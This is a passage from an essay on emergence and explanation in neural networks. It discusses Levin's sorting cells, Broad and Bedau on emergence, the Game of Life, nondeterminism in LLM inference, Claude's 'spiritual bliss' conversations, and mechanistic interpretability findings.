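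| 1B swaps with its left neighbour, 4S | 2S 1B 4S 3B | 0 of 3 |
| 1B swaps with its left neighbour, 2S | 1B 2S 4S 3B | 1 of 3 |
| 3B swaps with its left neighbour, 4S | 1B 2S 3B 4S | 0 of 3 |

The two types separate after one move and are fully mixed again by the end. A selection cell can cross the whole array in one swap, and its first target is the left end, whereas a bubble cell moves one place at a time. Small selection cells therefore tend to collect on the left before the bubble cells get there. This example is hand-picked and doesn't predict the 0.72. Predicting that figure would require a calculation over all starting orders and all sequences of moves.

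Zhang and colleagues proposed much the same explanation and tested it. An array of only selection cells needed about 1,096 swaps on average to sort itself, compared with about 2,449 for bubble cells and 2,483 for insertion cells. If differences in speed cause the clustering, it should be strongest in mixtures that include selection cells. To see whether the clustering would last, they used arrays in which ten cells shared each value, so that cells of the same type could stay together even after sorting. Clustering then lasted to the end in both mixtures with selection cells, at 0.65 and 0.70, but peaked early in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells. They concluded that speed could explain the result, though they did not derive the amount of clustering from the rules.

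The same experiment produced what they call delayed gratification, in which an array becomes less ordered on the way to a better order. Arrays did this more when some cells were frozen in place. For bubble cells, an index of this backtracking rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. Levin finds this remarkable because the rules include no step for dealing with a broken cell. But the index was already well above zero with no frozen cells, and it also rose in the ordinary, centrally controlled version of bubble sort. Frozen cells can force an array to backtrack even if no cell has a goal beyond its next swap.

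Critics object to both the claimed novelty of Michael Levin's sorting experiment and the vocabulary used to describe it. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post by vladiim, relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number acts for itself, the experiment concerns crowds of simple agents rather than the sorting programs that computer scientists have used for decades, and researchers have known since at least 1970 that such crowds can produce unexpected patterns. Chaiken (2025), a retired computer scientist, is more sympathetic in *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces* but also notes that similar local interactions produce interesting patterns quite generally. For Chaiken, the hard part is predicting the patterns without running the simulation. The self-published essay *Constraint, Not Ingression*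 (2026) accuses Levin of "cognitive inflation", the use of words like "learn" and "explore" for simpler and simpler systems until the words no longer exclude anything.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin write that "there is no magic here" and that everything in the arrays follows from the rules. Levin's Platonic space is therefore not an alternative to the swap rules for explaining any particular move. If it explains anything, it must do so the way mathematics does.

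### Do mathematical facts need a realm of their own?

*Constraint, Not Ingression* argues that mathematics only describes what physical constraints bring about. Snowflakes have six arms because of the angle at which water molecules bond, and sunflower seeds form spirals because each new one grows where there is most room. These explanations work well for snowflakes and sunflowers but less well for the Halley plot, which would have the same shape on a computer made of any material. Levin is right that some explanations rest on mathematics rather than on any particular physics.

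The exclusive-or network has an explanation of this kind. Without a cut-off, each weight pushes the output the same way whatever the other input is, so no choice of weights will work, and training must fail on every computer, however long it runs. This proof explains the failure better than a list of a million failed attempts would, and it doesn't require anything to have entered the computer from elsewhere.

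The cicadas are similar. A predator with a four-year cycle could meet a 12-year cicada every time the cicada emerges, but a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. We can check this by counting years. The number 13 is prime, which means, for example, that nobody can lay out 13 stones in several equal rows of more than one stone. Philosophers argue about whether such facts require numbers to exist. Alan Baker used these cicadas in 2005 to argue that they do, because our best explanation of the insects refers to numbers. Hartry Field had tried to show the opposite in 1980 by restating Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. But even philosophers who believe in numbers usually think numbers don't cause anything, so Levin needs more than ordinary Platonism.

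The rest of Levin's argument depends on his definition of a cause. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he counts A as a cause of B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened instead of something else. He accepts that this makes causes depend on the observer. The proof above causes the network to fail by that definition, and few people would object, since agreeing doesn't commit them to an outside force. His second test is whether changing A would have changed B. This works for a weight, which an engineer can change, but it is much harder to apply to the primeness of 13, which Levin himself insists nothing could change.

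### Strong emergence

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic argument for strong emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He thought that someone who knew how a clock's springs and wheels behave could work out what the clock would do. Chemistry seemed different, because chemists could study silver and chlorine separately, and in all their other compounds, and still have to make silver chloride to learn its properties. Broad suggested that there might be no knowledge, even in theory, that would let them deduce those properties beforehand, and that a separate law of nature might connect each compound with its properties.

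This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1925, but it did not last long. Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons in 1926, and a year later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate why two hydrogen atoms stick together. The equation therefore covered both separate atoms and their combination. Chemists still can't solve it exactly for large molecules, but that is a difficulty of calculation and doesn't call for a new law for each compound.

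Broad lacked the rule for how the parts behave together. Programmers wrote that rule for neural networks, so nobody has to discover it. Each unit multiplies, adds and applies a cut-off in the same way in the exclusive-or network as in a language model. The outputs may still be extremely hard to anticipate, but that would make them only weakly emergent.

Broad also made an argument that quantum mechanics did not undermine. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see atoms directly. The archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia, but not what ammonia smells like to a person. David Chalmers argues similarly in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the lower level, and he finds exactly one clear case, consciousness.

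Whether Chalmers is right matters a great deal to whether a chatbot feels anything, but not to what it prints. Suppose a language model gives the word "calm" a probability of 80% after "I feel". A philosopher who believes that an experience accompanies the calculation and one who believes that none does will both get 80% from the same weights. If the experience raised the figure to 90%, it would have to change an activation somewhere, and the result would no longer match the arithmetic. A third philosopher might say that the experience is the calculation, in which case it helps to produce the word but isn't an additional cause.

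### Doing the calculation again

Someone who suspects that something beyond the mechanism affected a chatbot's answer can run the calculation again. Apart from hardware faults, the weights, the input, the random seed and the order of operations determine the result. The seed is a number that the program uses to generate its random choices, so the same seed always leads to the same choices. A spirit that changed the answer would escape detection only if it made the same change in every later run, on every computer and in every check with pencil and paper.

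Chatbots can seem to fail this test because they often give different answers to the same question. Usually the program has made different random choices. But answers can differ even at temperature zero, a setting at which the program always takes the most probable token, so chance should play no part.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a version of Qwen3 at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". *The Unseen Variable* identifies the model as the Qwen3 version with 235 billion weights.

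The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Errazine's short summary of the study, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order in which a computer adds and rounds numbers can change which word a model chooses. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits, the score for "Queens" is 100 plus four contributions of 0.4, and the score for "New" is 101. If the calculator adds the contributions to 100 one at a time, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time, and "New" wins by 101 to 100. If it adds the four contributions together first, it gets 1.6, rounds 101.6 to 102, and "Queens" wins. The two answers then continue from different words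 and can diverge further.

Engineers had known about rounding for a long time. According to Willison (2025), a common theory combined it with chance differences in which part of a chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argued instead that the main cause is how busy the server is. A server handles requests from several users in one batch. The size of the batch affects how the program splits up long sums, and therefore the order of the additions (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). The lab rewrote the relevant operations to use the same order for any batch size. The program became somewhat slower, but the same prompt then gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs.

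The original 80 answers depended on how many other people were using the server, but someone who had seen them might well have thought the model had a will of its own.

Recomputing a network's output doesn't rule out every further cause, but it leaves little for such a cause to explain. A spirit could influence the seed, the user's choice of words or the books in the training data. These are all inputs to the network or its training, so that influence wouldn't make neural networks any more mysterious. Many theologians hold that God keeps everything in existence, including the computer. That belief fits any output equally well, so it can't explain why a chatbot gave one answer rather than another. The sorting arrays' results can be recomputed too, provided that someone also records the order in which the cells took their turns.

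Outsiders can run this check on models with public weights, such as Qwen3, but not on ChatGPT or Claude, because their companies keep the weights private. A match shows only that the reason for the answer lies somewhere in the calculation, and doesn't explain why these weights favour that answer.

### When two copies of Claude talk to each other

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a system card describing Claude Opus 4 and its tests. It reported behavior that seems easy to interpret as spiritual. Researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk with little or no instruction. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Many conversations moved on to thanks, talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit words and emoji, and finally near-empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each,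 the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

It also appeared outside these open-ended conversations. When Anthropic gave the model particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful, in automated tests, about 13% of the exchanges reached the same state within 50 turns. Anthropic said that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and Fortune describes the drift as something the company's engineers neither trained for nor predicted. But gradient descent produces many things that nobody intends, so the engineers' lack of intent doesn't show that the drift came from anywhere other than training.

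The most developed ordinary explanation is feedback. In a June 2025 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the conversations to asking an image generator to copy a picture, then to copy the copy, and so on. A bias too slight to notice in one copy becomes a caricature after many. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, and Alexander suggested that this gives it a slight bias towards acting like a hippie. When two copies of Claude talk, each responds to the other's bias and adds its own.

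This effect could be strong. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each reply is 10% more mystical than the message before it. After 30 replies, the conversation is 1.1³⁰, or about 17, times as mystical as at the start. Now suppose that every second message comes from a person who wants help with a spreadsheet, and that each of their messages is 10% less mystical than the one before it. Each pair of messages multiplies the total by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 30 messages the conversation is slightly less mystical than when it began. The same model could therefore seem ordinary to nearly everyone who uses it. Feedback of this kind would also fit the lower rate in conversations that had a task.

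Feedback explains why a leaning grows, but not why Claude leans towards bliss rather than football. Its character training may contribute, and so may the human writing it learned from, which includes plenty of spiritual dialogue and fiction in which machines wonder whether they are conscious. The system card doesn't establish which matters more, and Alexander offers his account as a guess. The conversations also don't show whether Claude experiences anything, because the same words would appear whether or not it does.

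Even the content of the conversations is a poor fit for a spirit. According to the system card, the copies hardly ever mentioned supernatural beings, and their spirituality was mostly irreligious, with echoes of Buddhism. Anthropic could test the ordinary explanations by repeating the conversations with a version of the model that had no character training. If the drift disappeared, that training would be the likely source; otherwise, the next place to look would be the training text.

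## The view that the parts and their interactions suffice

A flock of starlings can turn all at once without a leader, because each bird reacts to the birds around it. Many scientists and philosophers think the surprising behaviour of neural networks arises in much the same way, from billions of parts that each follow a simple rule and act on one another. On this view, a network's behaviour follows from its weights, inputs and arithmetic, and nothing from outside is needed to explain it.

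If rerunning a network's calculation gives the same output, that is good evidence that outputs come from the network's parts and their interactions. It is less clear whether saying so explains the outputs, because it is equally true of every output.

### Derivable, but only step by step

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave the definition that later writers usually start from. He considers a system made of small parts, a rule that updates the parts from one moment to the next (the "microdynamic"), and a fact about the whole (a "macrostate"), such as whether a pattern keeps growing. The fact is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system, applying the rule one step at a time.

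Many facts about the future fail this test. An astronomer who treats a planet's orbit as a simple ellipse can calculate where the planet will be in 100 years without first working out where it will be in 50. For a weakly emergent fact there is no such shortcut. Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, whatever people happen to know. An imaginary calculator of enormous speed would finish sooner than we would, but it would still have to go through the steps. (Researchers call a process with no shortcut computationally irreducible.)

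Weak emergence is therefore much more modest than strong emergence, which Bedau calls "uncomfortably like magic". He finds no thriving science that uses strong emergence.

### A glider in four steps

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells update together:

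- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.

The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five live cells. Here # marks a live cell.

```
    Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D
1   . # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
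2   . . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
3   # # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
4   . . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At each step two cells die and two come alive.

| Step | Cells that die (live neighbours) | Cells that come alive (their three live neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 (1), A3 (1) | A2 (B1, A3, B3), B4 (A3, B3, C3) |
| 2 | A2 (1), B3 (4) | A3 (A2, B3, B4), C4 (B3, C3, B4) |
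| 3 | C2 (1), A3 (1) | B2 (C2, A3, C3), D3 (C2, C3, C4) |
| 4 | B2 (1), C3 (4) | C2 (B2, C3, D3), D4 (C3, D3, C4) |

After four steps, a glider's original shape reappears one cell further right and one cell further down. The rule contains nothing about shapes or movement, and no cell moves, but most people who watch a glider on a screen see a small object crawling diagonally.

A lone glider is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because its future is easy to derive once someone has noticed the repetition. After 4,000 steps, if nothing gets in its way, it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal, and nobody needs to calculate the steps in between. Bedau's own cases are less orderly. One is the R-pentomino, which also starts with five live cells:

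```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

This pattern spreads, breaks up and throws off gliders. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the gliders that have flown off, what remains fits into a 51-by-109-cell region. Another of his cases is whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider. Of the two random patterns he shows, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115.

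Bedau admits he has no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut. His evidence is that nobody has found one, which was also true of gliders before anyone noticed that they repeat. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two related complaints. Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, describes weak emergence as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole. The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that a definition based on what we can't derive is really about our knowledge. Bedau can answer that whether a shortcut exists doesn't depend on what anyone knows. But when people call a particular system weakly emergent, they are usually reporting that they looked for a shortcut and didn't find one.

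David Chalmers accepts that weak emergence depends on the observer. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. By that definition, a glider is weakly emergent for someone who sees one for the first time, although it is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

Neural networks fit Bedau's definition reasonably well, especially during training. Each update depends on the weights that the previous update produced, and for a large network nobody knows how to compute the final weights without running the updates in between. But as with the R-pentomino, a shortcut may still exist that nobody has found.

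### Knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. He disagreed with some of his colleagues, who concluded from this that the only fundamental research left was research on those laws. He argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

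His first example is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to slip through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which it does about 30 billion times a second. Over time the molecule spends as long in one orientation as in the other, and the laws of physics are the same for both. A molecule of hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, should also flip in theory, but nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. Anderson says that sugar molecules, which have about 40 atoms, never flip, and that the ones living things make all twist the same way.

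The laws are the same in all four cases. But someone who studies sugar has to know which way it twists, and the laws alone don't determine that. Physicists call this broken symmetry. Anderson argues that larger systems need new concepts, and that people have to think of them.

Superconductivity, in which some very cold metals lose all electrical resistance, shows how long it can take to explain a phenomenon from known laws. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. A physicist in 1940 could have correctly said that superconductivity followed from known laws without knowing why it happened.

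The Game of Life shows how a sensible attempt to build up from the parts can go wrong. Suppose that 37% of the cells on a large grid are alive, scattered at random. A dead cell then has a 28% chance of having exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell has a 52% chance of having two or three. The share of cells alive at the next step is therefore

0.63 × 0.28 + 0.37 × 0.52 ≈ 0.37.

If the same calculation held at every step, the share of live cells would stay at 37%. In an actual run, it eventually falls to about 3%. The calculation treats each cell's state as independent of its neighbours', but new cells come alive only next to live ones, so live cells soon cluster and the percentages no longer apply.

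Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, reports a similar failure. Simple models of the whole grid predicted its behaviour well once Schmickl had fitted them to simulations, but a shortcut model built up from the rule for single cells did not. The title goes further than the result requires, because applying the rule cell by cell still gives the right answer.

Applying the rule cell by cell is routine for a neural network, because a computer calculates the output from the weights every time someone runs it. In that respect networks are easier than Anderson's metals, since Anderson expected it to be nearly impossible to rebuild complex matter from its laws. But running the network does not supply the missing idea, so the 1940 physicist's other problem remains.

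### Two ways for an account to be complete

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes an enormous layout of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets it up to test 641. One stretch of dominoes will fall only if the chain reaction finds a divisor. An onlooker points to a domino in that stretch and asks why it is still standing.

One reply is that the domino before it never fell. This is true, and someone patient enough could describe every domino in the layout and derive exactly which ones fell. Another reply is that 641 is prime. Only someone who has heard this second reply can tell straight away that the domino would also have stayed up for 643, which is prime, and would have fallen for 645, which is divisible by 5.

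Everything that happened can be derived from the record of every domino, but the onlooker could read all of it and not learn why the domino stood rather than fell. People can also explain why something happens before anyone can derive it. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out why some heat engines can get more work from their fuel than others, although he and many other scientists then thought heat was a fluid.

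Arguments about neural networks often confuse claims about the derivation with claims about the answer. "It's only multiplication and addition" correctly describes how an output is derived. It is compatible with "Nobody knows why it gave that answer," a claim about the answer that is often correct for the same output.

### The complaint that "emergence" explains nothing

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to treating "emergent" as an explanation when an output follows from the parts but nobody can say why it happened. The usual definition of emergence, in which high-level behaviour arises from many low-level elements, covers everything larger than a quark. He compares calling something emergent to pointing at a market crash and saying "It's not a quark!" Someone told that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions, and would learn as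 much from being told that it is "magic".

Calling the drift "emergent" doesn't explain why the two copies of Claude ended up talking about cosmic unity, since the word would fit equally well if they had ended up talking about football. The feedback explanation can be tested, because it implies that the drift should weaken when one side of the conversation keeps asking about a spreadsheet.

Yervant Kulbashian, who leads an applied AI team at a robotics company, made a similar complaint in a 2023 essay, *“Emergence” isn’t an explanation, it’s a prayer*. Mind Matters (2023) quotes his point that people can call something emergent only in retrospect. In October 2025, IAI published the philosopher John Heil's *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*. According to its introduction, Heil charges that people who appeal to emergence mistake gaps in our explanations for gaps in reality.

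The complaint also appeals to people who reject materialism. In its report on Heil's article, Mind Matters called emergence an "escape hatch" for materialists. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. But showing that one explanation is empty is not evidence for its rivals. A critic who proposes a designer or a spirit instead still has to say what that would lead us to expect.

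Defenders of the word "emergent" reply that it was never supposed to be the whole explanation. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017), the forum user DragonGod compares it with "recursive". The sorting method quicksort is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller pieces of the list. Someone who knew only this couldn't write the program but would know what kind of program to look for. In the same way, calling a property "emergent" means that the whole has it, no part has it, and the interactions between the parts produce it.

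A commenter on DragonGod's post points out that that relation is everywhere. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, but nobody calls a brain's weight emergent. The commenter suspects that most people who use the word mean something more exciting that they haven't defined.

In the comments on *Is Emergence Magic?*, another defender makes the narrower claim that the word "emergence" picks out one class of explanations and excludes others. This version holds up better because researchers can test it. If a language model's skill at translation is emergent in this sense, they shouldn't expect to find a single neuron that translates or a programmer who wrote a translation routine. They might be wrong, since some image classifiers do have single neurons that respond to cats.

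The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky has no objection to saying that something "emerges from" something else, as long as the speaker then gives a specific model that people can judge on its merits. Bry Willis, a reader who replied to Heil, similarly accepts using "emergence" to point to a mechanism, as when the properties of water come from the way hydrogen and oxygen combine, but not as a substitute for one.

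### Summary variables that predict

Rizi (2025) argues in *What is emergence, after all?* that the model that follows the word "emergence" should be a coarse-graining, which replaces a great many detailed variables with a few summary ones and can still predict what happens. Many arrangements of the parts then count as the same state. Temperature is the standard example, since countless arrangements of fast and slow molecules give a gas the same temperature.

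Rizi also discusses measles, which spreads from one person to about 15 others when nobody is immune. If people mix evenly and 90% of them are immune, each case infects 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 others on average, and the outbreak grows. If 95% are immune, the figure is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. With just the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune and the share who are immune, a health official can explain why one town had an epidemic and another did not. That would be hard to work out from a complete record of every contact. The summary has limits, because people don't mix evenly and, as Rizi notes, it also matters who gets the vaccine.

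A weakly emergent system can have an explanation of this kind. Bedau describes a simulated world, based on a model by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simple agents look for food, reproduce and die. Each agent has genes for its foraging strategy and another gene that sets how often its genes mutate. Nobody sets the population's mutation rate, but in run after run it fell to roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. When natural selection had no influence on the mutation gene, the rates drifted in no consistent direction.

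The computer's record of every birth, meal and death is a derivation of this result, and Bedau and his colleagues proposed an explanation for it. With too little mutation, the population gets stuck on whatever strategy it has. With too much, it loses good strategies as fast as it finds them, so selection favours rates that balance the two. If they are right, a population with no good strategies to lose should mutate more. To test this, they scrambled every agent's foraging genes at step 333,333 of one run. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell back after the agents had found good strategies again. Bedau says they saw this regularly.

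Nobody could have predicted which agent would starve on which day without running the simulation, but a few summary variables were enough to predict how the population would respond to a shock. The same could be true of a neural network. People could then explain much of what it does, even though nobody would ever follow all its arithmetic.

### Do language models qualify?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply this standard to language models. They think that researchers should speak of emergence only when they have found coarse-grained variables inside the network that predict its behaviour, so that someone who knows these variables no longer needs the individual weights and activations. They expect at least some of five conditions to hold:

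- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses a compressed representation to do its task better.
- **Novel bases:** the system develops a small set of elements, like an alphabet, from which it builds up what it represents.
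- **Generalisation:** what the system acquired for one task also works for others.

Impressive performance is not on the list because networks differ from simpler physical systems. Water molecules are all alike and form ice without being adjusted individually, while training adjusts each weight in a language model separately, using an enormous amount of text. Krakauer and colleagues call the first case "knowledge-out" and the second "knowledge-in". When a trained system does something clever, the ability may simply have come from the data. In the extreme case, a network that copied every detail of its training text and summarized none of it might answer very well, but nothing about it would be emergent.

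Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. One of the better candidates is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its activations contained a representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. That looks like compression, since a board position holds all the information from earlier moves that is needed to work out which moves are legal next. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

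Another proposed sign of emergence, "double descent", is weaker. As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. The same thing can happen when someone fits an ordinary curve to data points, so it doesn't show that anything inside the network has reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues also consider emergent abilities, which are skills that large models have and small ones lack. They judge the evidence for all the kinds of claim they examine to be provocative but incomplete.

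Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, starts from Bedau's definition and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that nobody can work out a network's abilities analytically from the behaviour of each neuron, and that the only way to discover them is to train the network and observe it. He also argues that nobody can infer the behaviour of the neurons from the network's abilities. Havlík calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible" and concludes that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as many phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology.

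He has good evidence that training is hard to predict. He cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen (2021), in which changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as choosing a whole new set of starting weights.

The irreducibility argument is weaker. No summary, emergent or not, lets us work backwards to the details it leaves out. We can't recover the speeds of molecules from a thermometer reading, or tell from the answers to the four exclusive-or questions alone whether a network counted its inputs or compared them. But anyone can work forwards from that network's formulas to the function it computes. Perhaps this becomes impossible somewhere between two hidden units and several billion, but Havlík's case for this rests mostly on complexity and on analogies with other sciences. He also says that an ability "cannot be deduced" from the neurons. This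 is a stronger claim than any Bedau makes, since Bedau insists that weakly emergent facts can be derived by running the steps.

Suppose researchers found a handful of variables inside a language model that predicted most of what it wrote. For Krakauer and colleagues, that would show that the model was emergent. Havlík would call it emergent with or without the discovery, and he says trying to demystify emergence with a mechanistic explanation is not a satisfactory goal. Krakauer and colleagues have the more useful standard because it gives researchers something to look for, while almost any large network meets Havlík's without being examined.

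### A derivation nobody can survey

Bedau concedes that a simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to "survey". Mathematicians and philosophers had already argued about that word. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two regions that share a border may have the same colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check.

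Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it themselves. Nobody could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, so anyone who believed the theorem was trusting a computer, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Critics answered that mathematicians also take parts of very long handwritten proofs on trust. In 2005 Georges Gonthier confirmed the theorem using a program that checks every logical step. This made the theorem more certain but did not provide a short reason why four colours are enough.

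The arithmetic behind a chatbot's answer raises the same issue. Thinking Machines Lab asked a version of Qwen3 about Richard Feynman. The model nearly always gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", but server load occasionally changed this to "New York City". Why did it print "Queens"?

That model uses about 22 billion of its weights for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 700 years to check the word "Queens". By Tymoczko's standard, we can know that the word follows from the weights, but we know it by experiment. The record of those multiplications is no better an explanation than the list of dominoes, even for someone who lived long enough to read it.

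In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Ordinary opacity can end with a discovery, as it did when researchers found out how aspirin works. The calculation behind "Queens" is currently opaque to everyone. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on which elements matter. No human will ever know every multiplication, but somebody might know a few hundred summary variables, if those were enough.

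In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that we explain an outcome by showing how it would have changed if someone had intervened on its cause, which means changing the cause without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. This test doesn't require anyone to survey anything. Thinking Machines Lab made such an intervention when it fixed the order of the program's additions, and the variation disappeared. This explains why the model sometimes printed "New York City" rather than "Queens", but we can't yet explain why it printed "Queens" rather than "Boston". A busy server can change which of two almost equally likely phrases the model prints, but it is very unlikely to make the model print a city that had a very low probability. To explain why the model printed "Queens" rather than "Boston", someone would have to intervene on the question, the weights or the training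 text.

Anyone who has a network's weights can find out what would have happened under any change by making that change and running the program again. Woodward's test, taken literally, therefore seems to have the odd consequence that the complete network is an excellent explanation of its own behaviour.

Lillicrap and Kording's account rules that out. They think understanding a network means compressing it into something small enough for a person to hold in mind, and a list of 235 billion weights compresses nothing. They would not expect to compress an explanation of "Queens" much either, since a birthplace is an arbitrary fact, like balloons being made of rubber. They suggest instead studying the short program that builds and trains a network. Someone could use it to explain how a model comes to store facts that appear in its training text, but not why it chose this phrase over a close alternative.

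Suppose researchers found a small group of features inside Qwen3 and could turn "Queens" into "Boston" by changing one of them. That would explain the contrast by Woodward's test. Lillicrap and Kording could accept the explanation for this one fact and still deny that anyone understood the network, because separate explanations of millions of facts would together be nearly as long as the list of weights. In Humphreys's terms, the calculation would stay opaque until someone knew everything else that mattered. Tymoczko's point would also stand, because the researchers would have learned all this by running the program.

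## The view that people can find the mechanisms inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that features for Texas became active along the way, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When they suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

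The right answer alone would not have shown much, because the model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Memory of that kind can't explain "Sacramento", since the question still said Dallas. The model must have reached its answer at least partly by way of Texas. (It had a shortcut as well, because some features for Dallas promoted "Austin" directly.)

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly work by proposing a set of steps inside a network, changing one of them, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Defenders of the approach think trained networks contain procedures that people can find and follow. They can point to fairly complete accounts of a few small networks and partial accounts of how large ones answer particular questions.

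### Why there should be anything to find

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that networks contain implicit explanations and that researchers can extract them. They argue that training data reflect regular patterns in the world. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. A network that correctly predicts positions it has never seen can't have memorised them, so it must contain something that serves the same purpose as the equation. Training that produces good answers to new questions therefore tends to leave structure inside the network.

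This makes the search reasonable but doesn't guarantee success. The structure might be too complicated for anyone to follow, and the argument doesn't apply to answers that a network has memorised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memory or on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

They also require an explanation to do more than predict a network's outputs. For example, the explanation "It counts the inputs that are 1 and cancels a count of two" correctly predicts all four outputs of an exclusive-or network that compares its inputs, but it is wrong about how that network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own.

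They borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether some activations represent a property, such as being in Texas:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network does its task less well if someone removes that information.
- Someone can insert the information where it doesn't belong and make the network err in the way one would expect.

A network can pass the first test and fail the other two. For example, a hidden unit might carry information that the network never uses because the unit's outgoing weight is zero. The California experiment is an example of the third test, since the model answered a question about Dallas as if it were about a city in California.

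### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The best-known success concerns a network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add any two hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 113.

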